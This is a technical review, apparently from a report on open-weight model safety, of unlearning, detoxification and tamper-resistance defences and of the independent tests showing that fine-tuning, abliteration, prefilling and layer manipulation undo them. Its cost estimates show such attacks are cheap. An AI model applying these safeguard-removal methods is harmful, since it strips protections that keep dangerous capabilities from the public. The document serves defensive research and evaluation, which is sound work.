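Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, took a technique for correcting facts in a model and applied it to harmful answers. DINM needs only one example, made up of a harmful question inside a jailbreak prompt, an unsafe answer and a safe answer. It runs both answers through the model and compares the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It then picks the layer where the two differ most:

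ℓ_toxic = argmax_ℓ ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖₂.

DINM trains a single weight matrix in that layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The training loss has one term that makes the safe answer more probable and another that penalises changes in how the model responds to an ordinary question.

Wang and colleagues then varied the question, the jailbreak prompt or both. Across these variations, detoxifying raised the average share of safe answers from 44% to 87% in Llama-2-7B-chat and from 47% to 97% in Mistral-7B. Picking the layer at random worked much worse, so searching for a "toxic" layer does seem to help.

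Part of the improvement came from a sentence that DINM adds to the end of every user's question. Without it, the share of safe answers to new questions with new jailbreak prompts fell from 78% to 52% in Llama and from 94% to 61% in Mistral. The original models scored 21% and 49%, respectively. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave out the sentence, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for an open release.

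The edit also lowered Mistral's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 51% to 48%, partly because the model began to refuse harmless ones, such as which city is home to the International Criminal Court. Edited models tended to repeat themselves, too.

### RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced both the WMDP test and RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a form of machine unlearning. That field grew out of privacy law and the need to remove a person's data from a trained model. The first version of the paper had a more complicated method, CUT, which steered the model's hidden states towards those of a novice in the subject. The team later found that CUT worked by making the hidden states very large and that the direction didn't matter, so RMU uses a random one.

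It minimises

L = L_forget + α · L_retain, where

L_forget = E_{x ∈ D_forget} [ (1/n_x) Σ_{t ∈ x} ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² ]

L_retain = E_{x ∈ D_retain} [ (1/n_x) Σ_{t ∈ x} ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² ].

The terms are:

- D_forget is a collection of texts on the dangerous subject. Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. D_retain is harmless text, in their case from Wikipedia.
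- E is the average over the texts x in a collection, and n_x is the number of tokens in a text.
- M_updated(t) is the hidden state at token t in one chosen layer of the model under treatment. M_frozen(t) is the hidden state at the same place in an untouched copy.
- u is a random vector of length 1, which stays the same throughout training, and c sets how large the target is. The team used 6.5 for one model and 300 for two others.
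- α sets how much weight the harmless text gets. It ranged from 350 to 1,600.

The forget term pushes the hidden state for every dangerous text towards the same large, meaningless vector, which the later layers can't use. The retain term keeps the hidden states for harmless text where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

In Yi-34B, a chat model with 34 billion weights, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP from 75% to 31% and on the cybersecurity questions from 50% to 29%, where random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 73% to 71%. Li and colleagues also tried three older unlearning methods on a smaller model, and two of them removed less of the knowledge and left the model almost unable to hold a conversation. RMU also lowered accuracy on 122 more sensitive biology questions that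 the team had kept private.

RMU removed too much knowledge in neighbouring fields. Yi-34B's score on the virology part of MMLU dropped from 57% to 22%, no better than guessing, and its score on the computer security part dropped from 84% to 46%. Both parts contain introductory questions that a nursing student or a network administrator might ask.

### SOUL

Most unlearning methods, including RMU, minimise some version of

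ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ · ℓ_r(θ; D_r),

where θ stands for the weights, ℓ_f is a loss on the text to forget, ℓ_r is a loss on the text to retain, and λ balances the two. The forget loss might punish the model for predicting the unwanted text correctly, or reward it for answering "I don't know". Too strong a push ruins the model, while too weak a push leaves the knowledge in place.

*SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept these losses but used a second-order optimiser. An ordinary optimiser moves each weight according to the slope of the loss. A second-order optimiser also uses the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes, so it can take longer steps where the curvature is low and shorter ones where it is high.

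They had a theoretical reason for this choice. An older technique, influence unlearning, estimates in one step what the weights would have been if the developer had never trained on the unwanted data. Its formula has the same form as a step of Newton's method, the classic second-order algorithm:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η · H⁻¹ g,

where g is the slope, H is the matrix of curvatures and η is the step size. One step is a crude estimate, so SOUL takes many. For a model with seven billion weights, H would have about 49 quintillion entries. SOUL therefore uses an existing optimiser called Sophia, which estimates one curvature value per weight:

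θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η · clip(m_t / max(γh_t, ε), 1).

Here m_t is a running average of recent slopes and h_t is the estimated curvature. The constants γ and ε keep the divisor from getting too close to zero, and "clip" caps the size of each step. Jia and colleagues report that SOUL consistently beat first-order optimisers across several unlearning tasks and models.

### What ten harmful examples did to the detoxified models

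Gong and colleagues applied each method with its official data, using 10 examples for DINM, 200 for SOUL and between 160 and 600 for RMU. They then fine-tuned the detoxified models with LoRA on the same ten harmful examples that had broken the undefended models. The first four columns of figures in the table give attack success rates on the 50 test questions, so each answer counts for two percentage points. The last column gives the change in utility from detoxification alone.

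| Method | Model | Original | Detoxified | Detoxified, then attacked | Attacked without detoxification | Utility change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | Llama | 2% | 0% | 90.7% | 90.7% | −2.4 |
| DINM | Beaver | 40% | 24% | 78.7% | 78.7% | −1.3 |
| DINM | Mistral | 64% | 8% | 82.0% | 88.7% | −1.8 |
| RMU | Llama | 2% | 4% | 94.7% | 90.7% | −1.9 |
| RMU | Beaver | 40% | 40% | 78.0% | 78.7% | +1.1 |
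| RMU | Mistral | 64% | 68% | 78.7% | 88.7% | −0.2 |
| SOUL | Llama | 2% | 4% | 84.7% | 90.7% | −2.3 |
| SOUL | Beaver | 40% | 32% | 82.7% | 78.7% | +0.4 |
| SOUL | Mistral | 64% | 34% | 64.0% | 88.7% | −3.8 |

Before the attack, DINM reduced the number of questions that Mistral, the most harmful of the three models, answered harmfully to 4 of 50. Fine-tuning on ten examples then raised the count back up to 41. Llama and Beaver each gave as many harmful answers after the attack with DINM as without it.

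DINM did no better on newer or larger models. It left Llama-3-8B at 6% and lowered Qwen-2-7B from 30% to 20%. After the attack, Llama-3-8B reached 88% and Qwen-2-7B about 86%, slightly more than the 86% and 80% that Gong and colleagues measured without detoxification. DINM lowered Llama-2-13B from 2% to 0%, but the attack then raised it to 96%.

Mistral treated with SOUL is the one clear exception. The attack raised its rate of harmful answers only to the original 64%, about 25 points below the undefended model after the same attack. That was still nearly double the detoxified model's rate before the attack, and a different set of examples might have raised it further. Mistral with SOUL also lost more utility than any other combination in the table.

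Detoxification worked better against the attack that uses harmful questions without harmful answers. That attack raised the undefended Llama to 83% but the DINM version to only 27%. Mistral stayed at 12% with DINM and reached 25% with SOUL. RMU gave little protection, with Llama reaching 73%. But collections of harmful answers are public, so an attacker can use them as well.

### Three explanations for the failure

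Gong and colleagues suggest that unlearning barely changes a well-aligned model's weights because the model rarely produces harmful text, so the unlearning loss is low from the start. This explanation fits the results before the attack, when DINM lowered the success rate by 56 points in Mistral, 16 in Beaver and 2 in Llama, although Llama's rate was only 2% to begin with. It doesn't explain why the attack still succeeded on Mistral, where DINM had plenty to correct.

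They also point to the small, uniform datasets. More data might help, but the tests used only one amount for each method and model, so they don't show whether it would. Other evidence suggests that a shortage of examples is a minor cause. DINM generalised from a single example to many kinds of harmful question. Li and colleagues used the earlier version of RMU with a large corpus to make a model unlearn cybersecurity, but further fine-tuning on that corpus brought the knowledge back.

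RMU did poorly for a simpler reason, as the test measured something RMU doesn't try to change. RMU targets knowledge of biology and hacking, but most of the 50 test questions concern fraud, hate speech, violence and other crime, and only one is about malware. The judge also labels answers as harmful or not without checking whether their science is right. These results show that RMU doesn't protect refusals, but they are weak evidence about whether it removes dangerous knowledge.

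### Suppressed or erased?

The remaining explanation is that detoxification hides harmful abilities without removing them. Ideally, an unlearned model behaves as if it had never been trained on the unwanted data, even when someone tries to teach it the subject again. A model that has only suppressed the knowledge should recover it much faster than a model that never had it would learn it.

For ordinary harmful requests, the ten-example attack is good evidence that DINM only suppresses harmful behavior. The ten questions and answers total about 1,100 tokens, less than two pages of text. After fine-tuning on them, Llama treated with DINM gave harmful answers to about 45 of the 50 test questions. It can't have learned the content of those answers from so little text, so it must have kept the ability to write them.

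Wang and colleagues hoped to do more than suppress toxicity, and they trained a probe to measure how "toxic" the weights in the edited layer were. Conventional safety training left this measure almost unchanged and instead steered the model's internal signals around those weights. DINM left the signals alone and lowered the toxicity of the weights, which the team described as a permanent adjustment. But the measured toxicity fell by only 2.72%, so the edit is unlikely to have erased it, and the team calls its account of the mechanism hypothetical.

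The evidence on specialised knowledge is more mixed. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to pick the right answers to WMDP questions after RMU. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask the information, but also wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. The probe results are consistent with both interpretations, because RMU pushes the hidden states toward a large random vector, which would make them unreadable even if the weights still held every fact.

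Studies of how RMU works suggest that it suppresses hazardous knowledge rather than removing it. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, show mathematically that RMU lowers the model's confidence in each next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, the model distorts its hidden states for every token that follows. Training that stops this distortion could bring the knowledge back. The sensitivity to keywords would also explain why RMU does so much damage to performance on introductory virology, which shares much of its vocabulary with dangerous virology.

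Relearning experiments can test whether a model has kept knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. But Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the same corpus they had used for unlearning, so the model could have learned the subject afresh from that text. Comparing the unlearned model with one that never learned the subject helps address this problem. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, the filtered models needed more text to recover than the RMU-treated model, which suggests that the RMU-treated model had kept some of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

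A cleaner test is to fine-tune on unrelated text. If the lost knowledge returns, it can't have come from the new examples. O'Brien and colleagues undid circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that also disrupts hidden states, by fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text. This means the knowledge was still in the weights, and that a well-meaning user could reverse this kind of defence by accident.

Distillation might leave suppressed knowledge behind. The developer would train a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. It could not learn facts that those outputs don't convey. If the new model then relearned the subject as slowly as a model trained on filtered data, that would be strong evidence that the knowledge had remained unused in the old model's weights. But the developer would have to pay for much of a second training run, which would undercut the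 main attraction of detoxification, its low cost.

### Unlearning since 2024

RMU is still a standard point of comparison. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (May 2026) builds on RMU and Adaptive RMU. Dang and colleagues proposed Adaptive RMU because RMU works less well in a model's middle and later layers. Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed scale c with one that depends on the size of the hidden state being disrupted.

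Other successors change what they disrupt. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that earlier methods disrupt hidden states without regard to which features they affect. Dangerous and harmless knowledge often overlap in those states, so the paper proposes a more selective disruption.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), also from May, deals with the problem of fine-tuning. Hidden states vary mostly along a few main directions, and the paper argues that RMU makes much of its change along them, where later training can easily reverse it. Its variant minimises

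E_{x ∈ D_forget} [ Σ_{t ∈ x} ‖P⊥(h(t)) − c·u‖² ],

where h(t) is the hidden state and P⊥ removes its main directions before the comparison with the random target. The pressure to forget then falls on the minor directions, which the paper considers harder to reverse.

This is a more promising aim than a lower score on the day of release, but Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, and that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. In their view, a developer can only hope to make the attack sufficiently laborious. Some tamper-resistance methods include the attack in training, but none of the three methods that Gong and colleagues tested did so.

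### Uses when nobody attacks the weights

Detoxification is more useful when the people using the model can't change it or don't try to. Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for closed models. A customer's fine-tuning might restore dangerous knowledge, but the provider can run RMU just before the model goes into service. The customer then can't retrain it without the provider's involvement.

Unlearning also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets past the model's refusals still has to draw out a usable answer. Li and colleagues tried an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful question. It jailbroke the ordinary Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. They tried only two questions, one on biology and one on cybersecurity, but Dang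 and colleagues also found that RMU models resisted jailbreaks.

Detoxifying an open-weight model before release protects people who run it unchanged and stops casual users from getting dangerous answers straight away. It is worthwhile for a poorly aligned model such as Mistral, where it cut harmful answers from 32 to 4 and lowered utility by less than two points. Developers should still assess the risk of release as if the model had not been detoxified, because an attacker can undo the detoxification by fine-tuning on ten examples.

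## Can a model be trained to resist changes to its weights?

Developers can try to train a model to resist harmful fine-tuning by strangers. In tamper-resistance training, the developer attacks a copy of the model, checks how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would have less effect. Several of these methods make attacks slower or less reliable, but none has kept a model both safe and useful when outside researchers tested it thoroughly.

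### Training against a simulated attack

Most of these methods solve some version of

min_θ λ_TR · E_{a ∼ A} [ L_TR(a(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where θ stands for the weights that the developer will publish and a(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack *a*, drawn from a collection A. L_TR is high when the attacked model is harmful, and L_retain is high when the unattacked model has lost ordinary ability. The two λ values set the balance. The problem has two levels because a(θ) is itself the result of training: the attacker minimises one loss inside the developer's attempt to minimise another.

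This version comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, who called their method TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). It works as follows:

1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal training. This safeguard doesn't need to resist tampering.
2. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps.
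3. The developer measures L_TR on the damaged copy and works out which change in the weights would lower it.
4. The developer applies that change to the original model, together with a second change that preserves its performance on harmless text.
5. The developer discards the copy and starts again with another attack. To remove dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds.

An exact calculation in the third step would have to trace how each original weight affects the outcome of all 64 steps of the attack, which would take a great deal of compute. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift, a(θ) = θ + Δ, even though Δ depends on θ. This makes the method practical, but the correction is only approximate.

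The choice of L_TR also mattered. When the team rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by training the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over many possible next words whenever it read dangerous text. The simulated attacker then made little progress at any point in its run.

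Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25%, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on the parts of MMLU unrelated to the dangerous subject.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other knowledge, no defence → TAR |
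|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On average, the attacks nearly undid RMU but recovered little of what TAR had removed. TAR also reduced unrelated knowledge by about 11 points, much more than RMU did.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 64% with TAR and 73% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Its reputation therefore comes from its results on specialised knowledge, although most misalignment attacks target refusals.

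### AntiDote

Simulating a full attack in every round is slow, and later attacks may not resemble the simulated ones. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaced the simulated fine-tuning with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes as input the model's hidden states for a harmful prompt and generates a LoRA correction meant to make the model answer.

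Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the defended model stays fixed while the hypernetwork learns to produce more damaging corrections. In the second, the hypernetwork stays fixed while the defender trains a LoRA correction of its own to cancel the damage. Both sides use the same loss,

L_harm = −E [ log σ( π(y_s | x) − π(y_h | x) ) ],

where x is a harmful prompt, y_s a safe answer, y_h a harmful one, π the log-probability that the attacked model gives to an answer, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the attacked model still finds the safe answer much more probable. The hypernetwork tries to raise it and the defender tries to lower it.

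The defender also trains on general tasks, with the malicious correction removed. Sanyal and colleagues credit this separation for keeping the reported loss of ability below 0.5%. The hypernetwork needs little compute, so three workstation GPUs (the processors used to train neural networks) were enough for models with up to 27 billion weights.

The AntiDote paper hardened ten models and then fine-tuned each on a mixture of 20% harmful and 80% harmless data. Between 5% and 10% of the AntiDote models' answers were harmful, compared with 32% to 44% for models with ordinary training and 24% to 33% for models with TAR. Booster, an older defence, came close with 8% to 14%.

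The mixture of mostly harmless data was probably a mild attack, because Booster did well against it but gave almost no protection in the harsher tests by Hossain and colleagues, described below. Those tests did not include AntiDote. The mixture is closer to what a customer might upload to a fine-tuning service than to what someone with a downloaded copy of the model would choose. The hypernetwork also makes one correction at a time, whereas a real attacker accumulates changes over many steps.

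### Making malicious training backfire

Self-degradation lets the attacker's training remove the safe behaviour, but is meant to make that training also ruin the model, so that it can no longer follow any instructions, including harmful ones.

*SDD* (Self-Degraded Defense; Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with ordinary fine-tuning on about 8,000 pairs, each matching a harmful request with a well-written answer about something else. For example, a request for help with bullying might get a short biography of J. K. Rowling. A language model that compares meanings checks that each answer is irrelevant to its request.

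The reasoning behind this starts from the attacker's goal, which the team writes as

max_θ p(y_c ≻ y_o | x),

the probability that the harmful answer y_c beats the model's original answer y_o to the request x. Training towards y_c makes y_o less probable. In a normal aligned model y_o is a refusal, so the attacker loses only the refusal. In an SDD model y_o is a good general-purpose answer, and pushing it down should damage the model's ability to write good answers of any kind.

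In their tests, fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate of the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat to 80%, while the SDD version stayed at 0%. This rate counts only answers with the highest harm score, so the SDD model may still give less harmful answers. The attack also lowered the SDD model's MMLU score from 47% to 29%, close to guessing, whereas harmless fine-tuning raised it to 49%. SDD protected the version of Llama-2-7B without chat training less well. After the attack, its harmfulness rate was 18%, compared with 43% for the undefended model.

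The theory behind SDD gives it weaker support than these figures do. Chen and colleagues prove that malicious training can reduce general ability in a simplified model under some conditions, but not that it must. An attacker can look for training settings that avoid the damage.

SEAM, a related method from 2025, aims at the damage more directly. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give its main loss as

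L_SD = sim( ∇L(harmful), ∇L(harmless) ),

where each ∇L is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the loss on that kind of data fastest, and "sim" is high when the two directions agree. Lowering L_SD turns them against each other, so a step that makes the model better at harmful tasks should make it worse at harmless ones.

### Slowing the attacker down

Convergence-rate control leaves the model's answers unchanged but tries to make further training impractically slow or unstable. Training moves each weight a small distance at every step, and the learning rate sets how far. Where the loss curves sharply, long steps overshoot, so the attacker has to take short ones. For the best method that uses only the slope of the loss, in the simplest class of problems, the guarantee requires

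k ≥ √( 2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε ) − 1

steps, where L is a bound on the curvature, ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ is the distance from the starting weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is the remaining error the attacker will accept. A larger L means more steps.

A developer can raise the curvature without changing what the model does. For example, the developer can rewrite a model that computes y = x as y = b · a · x, with a = 10,000 and b = 1/10,000. The output is the same, but changing b by 0.001 now changes the output by ten times x, so a small training step causes a large error in the output.

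Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, proposed using this effect to lock a model against all further training. A larger group with the same lead author, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, developed the method, SpecDef, and worked out where it fails. SpecDef splits a weight matrix W into UΣVᵀ, where the numbers in Σ, the singular values, measure how strongly W stretches its input in different directions. It multiplies the largest of these by a factor α to get Σ̃, then inserts an extra layer that cancels the change:

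W = (UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ)(UΣ̃Vᵀ).

Treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b this way takes under 15 seconds. Rosati and colleagues first made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn dangerous biology, then changed 25 singular values in each of five layers. Scores on ordinary tests moved by no more than one point. With α at 10,000, attempts to reteach the subject wrecked the model within about a dozen steps at every learning rate they tried. Reliably blocking harmful fine-tuning required an α of one million. At high enough values of α, the defence also held against three more sophisticated optimisers.

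SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as attacks, which is a large drawback for an open release. A company could not, for example, fine-tune the model to write in its house style. The defence is also easy to remove for someone who knows about it. The team concedes that an attacker could merge the inserted layers back into their neighbours.

Hiding the inserted layers better wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker can also undo the defence by adding layers. If M is the largest singular value in any of a model's *n* layers, adding at most (k − 1) · n layers can reduce it to M^(1/k). If M is one million, for example, tripling the number of layers reduces it to 100. Rosati and colleagues tried this on a model with 360 million weights after applying the defence to all its layers. Undoing the defence made the model four to ten times larger, depending on α. In the most heavily defended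 case, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

### Independent tests

TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues released in February 2026, is the broadest independent test of these defences. It tests 21 models against nine attacks: two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of malicious fine-tuning, and one attack that disturbs the model's hidden states as it runs. It searches for the most harmful attack settings that leave the model's general ability mostly intact. Training on harmful examples combined with jailbreak prompts was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average StrongREJECT score of 0.84.

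Of the five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the one with TAR resisted attacks best. Its worst score was about 0.76, which was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But TAR reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 points of that loss, and wrong answers for the rest. Another defence, CRL, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did not change the average after malicious attacks.

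Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion weights each, using the settings that the inventors recommended:

- Booster, CRL, SDD and a method called RSN-Tune left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's, on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
- TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.
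- CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet harmfulness after the attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

The result for SDD is especially informative because the search counted only attacks that left the model's abilities mostly intact, which are the attacks SDD is supposed to make impossible.

A further experiment shows that how well a defence appears to work depends strongly on the attack. The team limited the attacker to 64 steps and a dataset with only 2% harmful examples, and tuned the defences against that attack. Booster reduced the StrongREJECT score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under these limits. Against the full-strength attack, every version of Booster and TAR in this experiment still had a score of 0.82 or higher.

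TamperBench mostly uses fine-tuning, but an attacker may not need to train the model. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against two attacks that involve no training. Abliteration removes the internal signal behind refusals, and prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

Prefilling raised the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only a few percentage points, but abliteration was very effective. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, abliteration raised the rate from 13% to 85% for the ordinary model, from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. On AdvBench, another set, it raised the rate from 0% to 96% with SEAM and from 4% to over 60% with TAR.

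These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of abliteration on each question and counted a success if any of them worked. Choosing ten variants in advance still gave about 85% of the full effect on average. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, while Tamirisa and colleagues had used 64, so the original might do better or worse.

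Adding abliteration to the simulated attacks reduced the success of the two methods by 10% to 20%. This helps, but the defence again covers only the attacks its developer thought of. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or hidden states with far fewer resources.

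### Why developers and testers disagree

Casper and colleagues note that papers on new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred training steps at best. Some of this gap comes from the different units, since each step usually processes a batch of examples, and 300 steps with 32 examples each use 9,600 examples. Most of it comes from differences in how people run the tests.

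A defence trained on a narrow set of simulated attacks may resist only similar attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found that TAR was less reliable against LoRA-style fine-tuning and against some learning rates not used in its training. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR version of Llama-2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 3% to 57%, slightly above the undefended model's 50%.

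Changing only the learning rate can make a defence look strong or weak. Rosati and colleagues measured how many training steps it took to bring various models to 60% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. A model with TAR had not reached 60% after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, but took 66 steps at a higher one. At the learning rate that worked fastest for each model, an RMU model took 23 steps and an undefended Llama, which began at 48%, took 10. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* model took 126, far fewer than one would expect from its developers' tests of up to 10,000 steps, though the two tests trained and scored the models differently.

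A defence that damages the model can also look more effective than it is. A model that has become bad at biology in general will do badly on questions about dangerous biology, and an attack may not restore what the defence destroyed. Casper and colleagues report that the methods that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. A fair comparison has to show how harmful and how capable the model is before and after the attack.

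None of this implies bad faith, because a defence's inventors cannot test every combination of data, optimiser, learning rate and duration. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025), whose case studies include TAR, recommends limiting each claim to a well-defined set of attacks. A claim that a defence withstands 500 training steps means little without the settings, the data and a measure of the model's remaining ability.

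### What the steps cost

The number of steps says little about how much a defence would deter an attacker until it is converted into money:

cost = steps × seconds per step × number of GPUs × hourly price per GPU / 3,600.

Rosati and colleagues' enlarged model had about 5 billion weights and took 7.5 seconds per step. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 8 billion weights would take about 12 seconds per step. If the attacker uses LoRA on one GPU rented at an assumed $3 an hour, each step costs about one cent.

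| Steps | Example | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | Fastest relearning attack on TAR | 13 minutes | $0.66 |
| 500 | Default attack in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests | 1 hour 40 minutes | $5 |
| 10,000 | Longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models | 33 hours | $100 |

These figures are rough, but an error of a factor of five would hardly change the conclusion. An attacker who has to try 40 settings of 500 steps each would pay about $200. A single run would cost $10,000 only if the defence withstood a million steps. Casper and colleagues similarly warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

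The cost grows with the size of the model. On the same assumptions, 500 steps on a model with a trillion weights would cost about $625 in GPU time. The bigger obstacle at that size is the expertise needed to run training across many GPUs.

### Compute, data or skill?

Someone who only wants to remove a small or medium-sized model's refusals can do it with a few dollars of computing and as few as ten harmful examples. Skill matters a little more, since a careless attack can ruin the model or fail against a defence such as TAR. But ordinary software can search through settings automatically, as in TamperBench, and people without the skill can download a copy that someone else has tampered with.

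Data matters more when the attacker wants specialised knowledge that is missing from the weights. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the need for training data would hinder a real attacker. An attacker who doesn't know the subject would also struggle to judge whether the training text was good or the model's answers were correct. For this kind of harm, data and expertise are more plausible bottlenecks than computing power, and a defence that only increases the number of training steps needed doesn't make either harder to obtain.

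Extra steps and unstable training do stop people who aren't trying very hard. Rosati and colleagues recommend convergence-rate control for safety, such as preventing users from accidentally removing safeguards, but not for security against deliberate attacks. They think even requiring a large training budget would deter only attackers with little skill or money.

### Is strong resistance possible at all?

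No known proof rules out tamper resistance in general. Rosati and colleagues derived a limit for defences that work by slowing the attacker's training. They show that, under standard assumptions about neural networks, only changes to the weight matrices can raise the loss curvature without bound, and that an attacker can reverse these changes by making the model larger. The resources this takes grow in proportion to the model's size, far too slowly to stop a determined group. The proof does not cover defences that keep knowledge out of the weights.

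No defence can stop an attacker who can afford to train a new model, because that attacker can ignore the protected one. Tamirisa et al. and Rosati et al. both exclude such attackers from the start. The best possible defence would make tampering as expensive as training a new model, and TAR's 66 steps fall far short of that.

Instead of changing a protected model's weights, an attacker might also train an unprotected model to imitate it and then alter the copy, as *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* points out. The paper proposes scrambling the order in which the protected model ranks less likely words, which makes its outputs less informative to an imitator while preserving its usefulness.

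Instead of training, Rosati and colleagues suggest using hardware that verifies what software it is running, or encryption that allows only approved computations. Casper and colleagues note that encrypted computation can currently handle models with only tens of millions of weights, less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3-8B. Either technique would also prevent users from running and modifying the model as they like, which is much of what makes an open-weight release open.

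## How can a developer test an open model before release and decide whether to publish it?

No defence tested so far keeps a model both safe and useful under determined fine-tuning, so the developer of an open-weight model has to judge it by what an attacker could turn it into. Tests of the original model show only how it will respond to people who run it unchanged. An attacker may remove its refusals, train it on specialist material and connect it to a search engine. The developer has to make the same changes itself and test the result before deciding whether to publish.

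### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they called malicious fine-tuning. An ordinary misalignment attack makes a model willing to help with a harmful task, and malicious fine-tuning also tries to make it better at that task.

For biology, the team collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. They also let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to write and run code that solves capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

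OpenAI then compared the attacked model with closed and open-weight models. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below "High" capability in both areas. "High" is the level at which OpenAI's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, the attacked model might slightly increase the biological capability available to the public, but it did not substantially advance it. Both results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

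In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The case for releasing gpt-oss-120b therefore depended heavily on similar ability already being available.

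OpenAI has more skill and computing power than almost any criminal group, so its failure to push the model past o3 is meaningful evidence. But the weights stay public while training methods, datasets and tools improve, so an attacker in 2028 will have options OpenAI could not try in 2025. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

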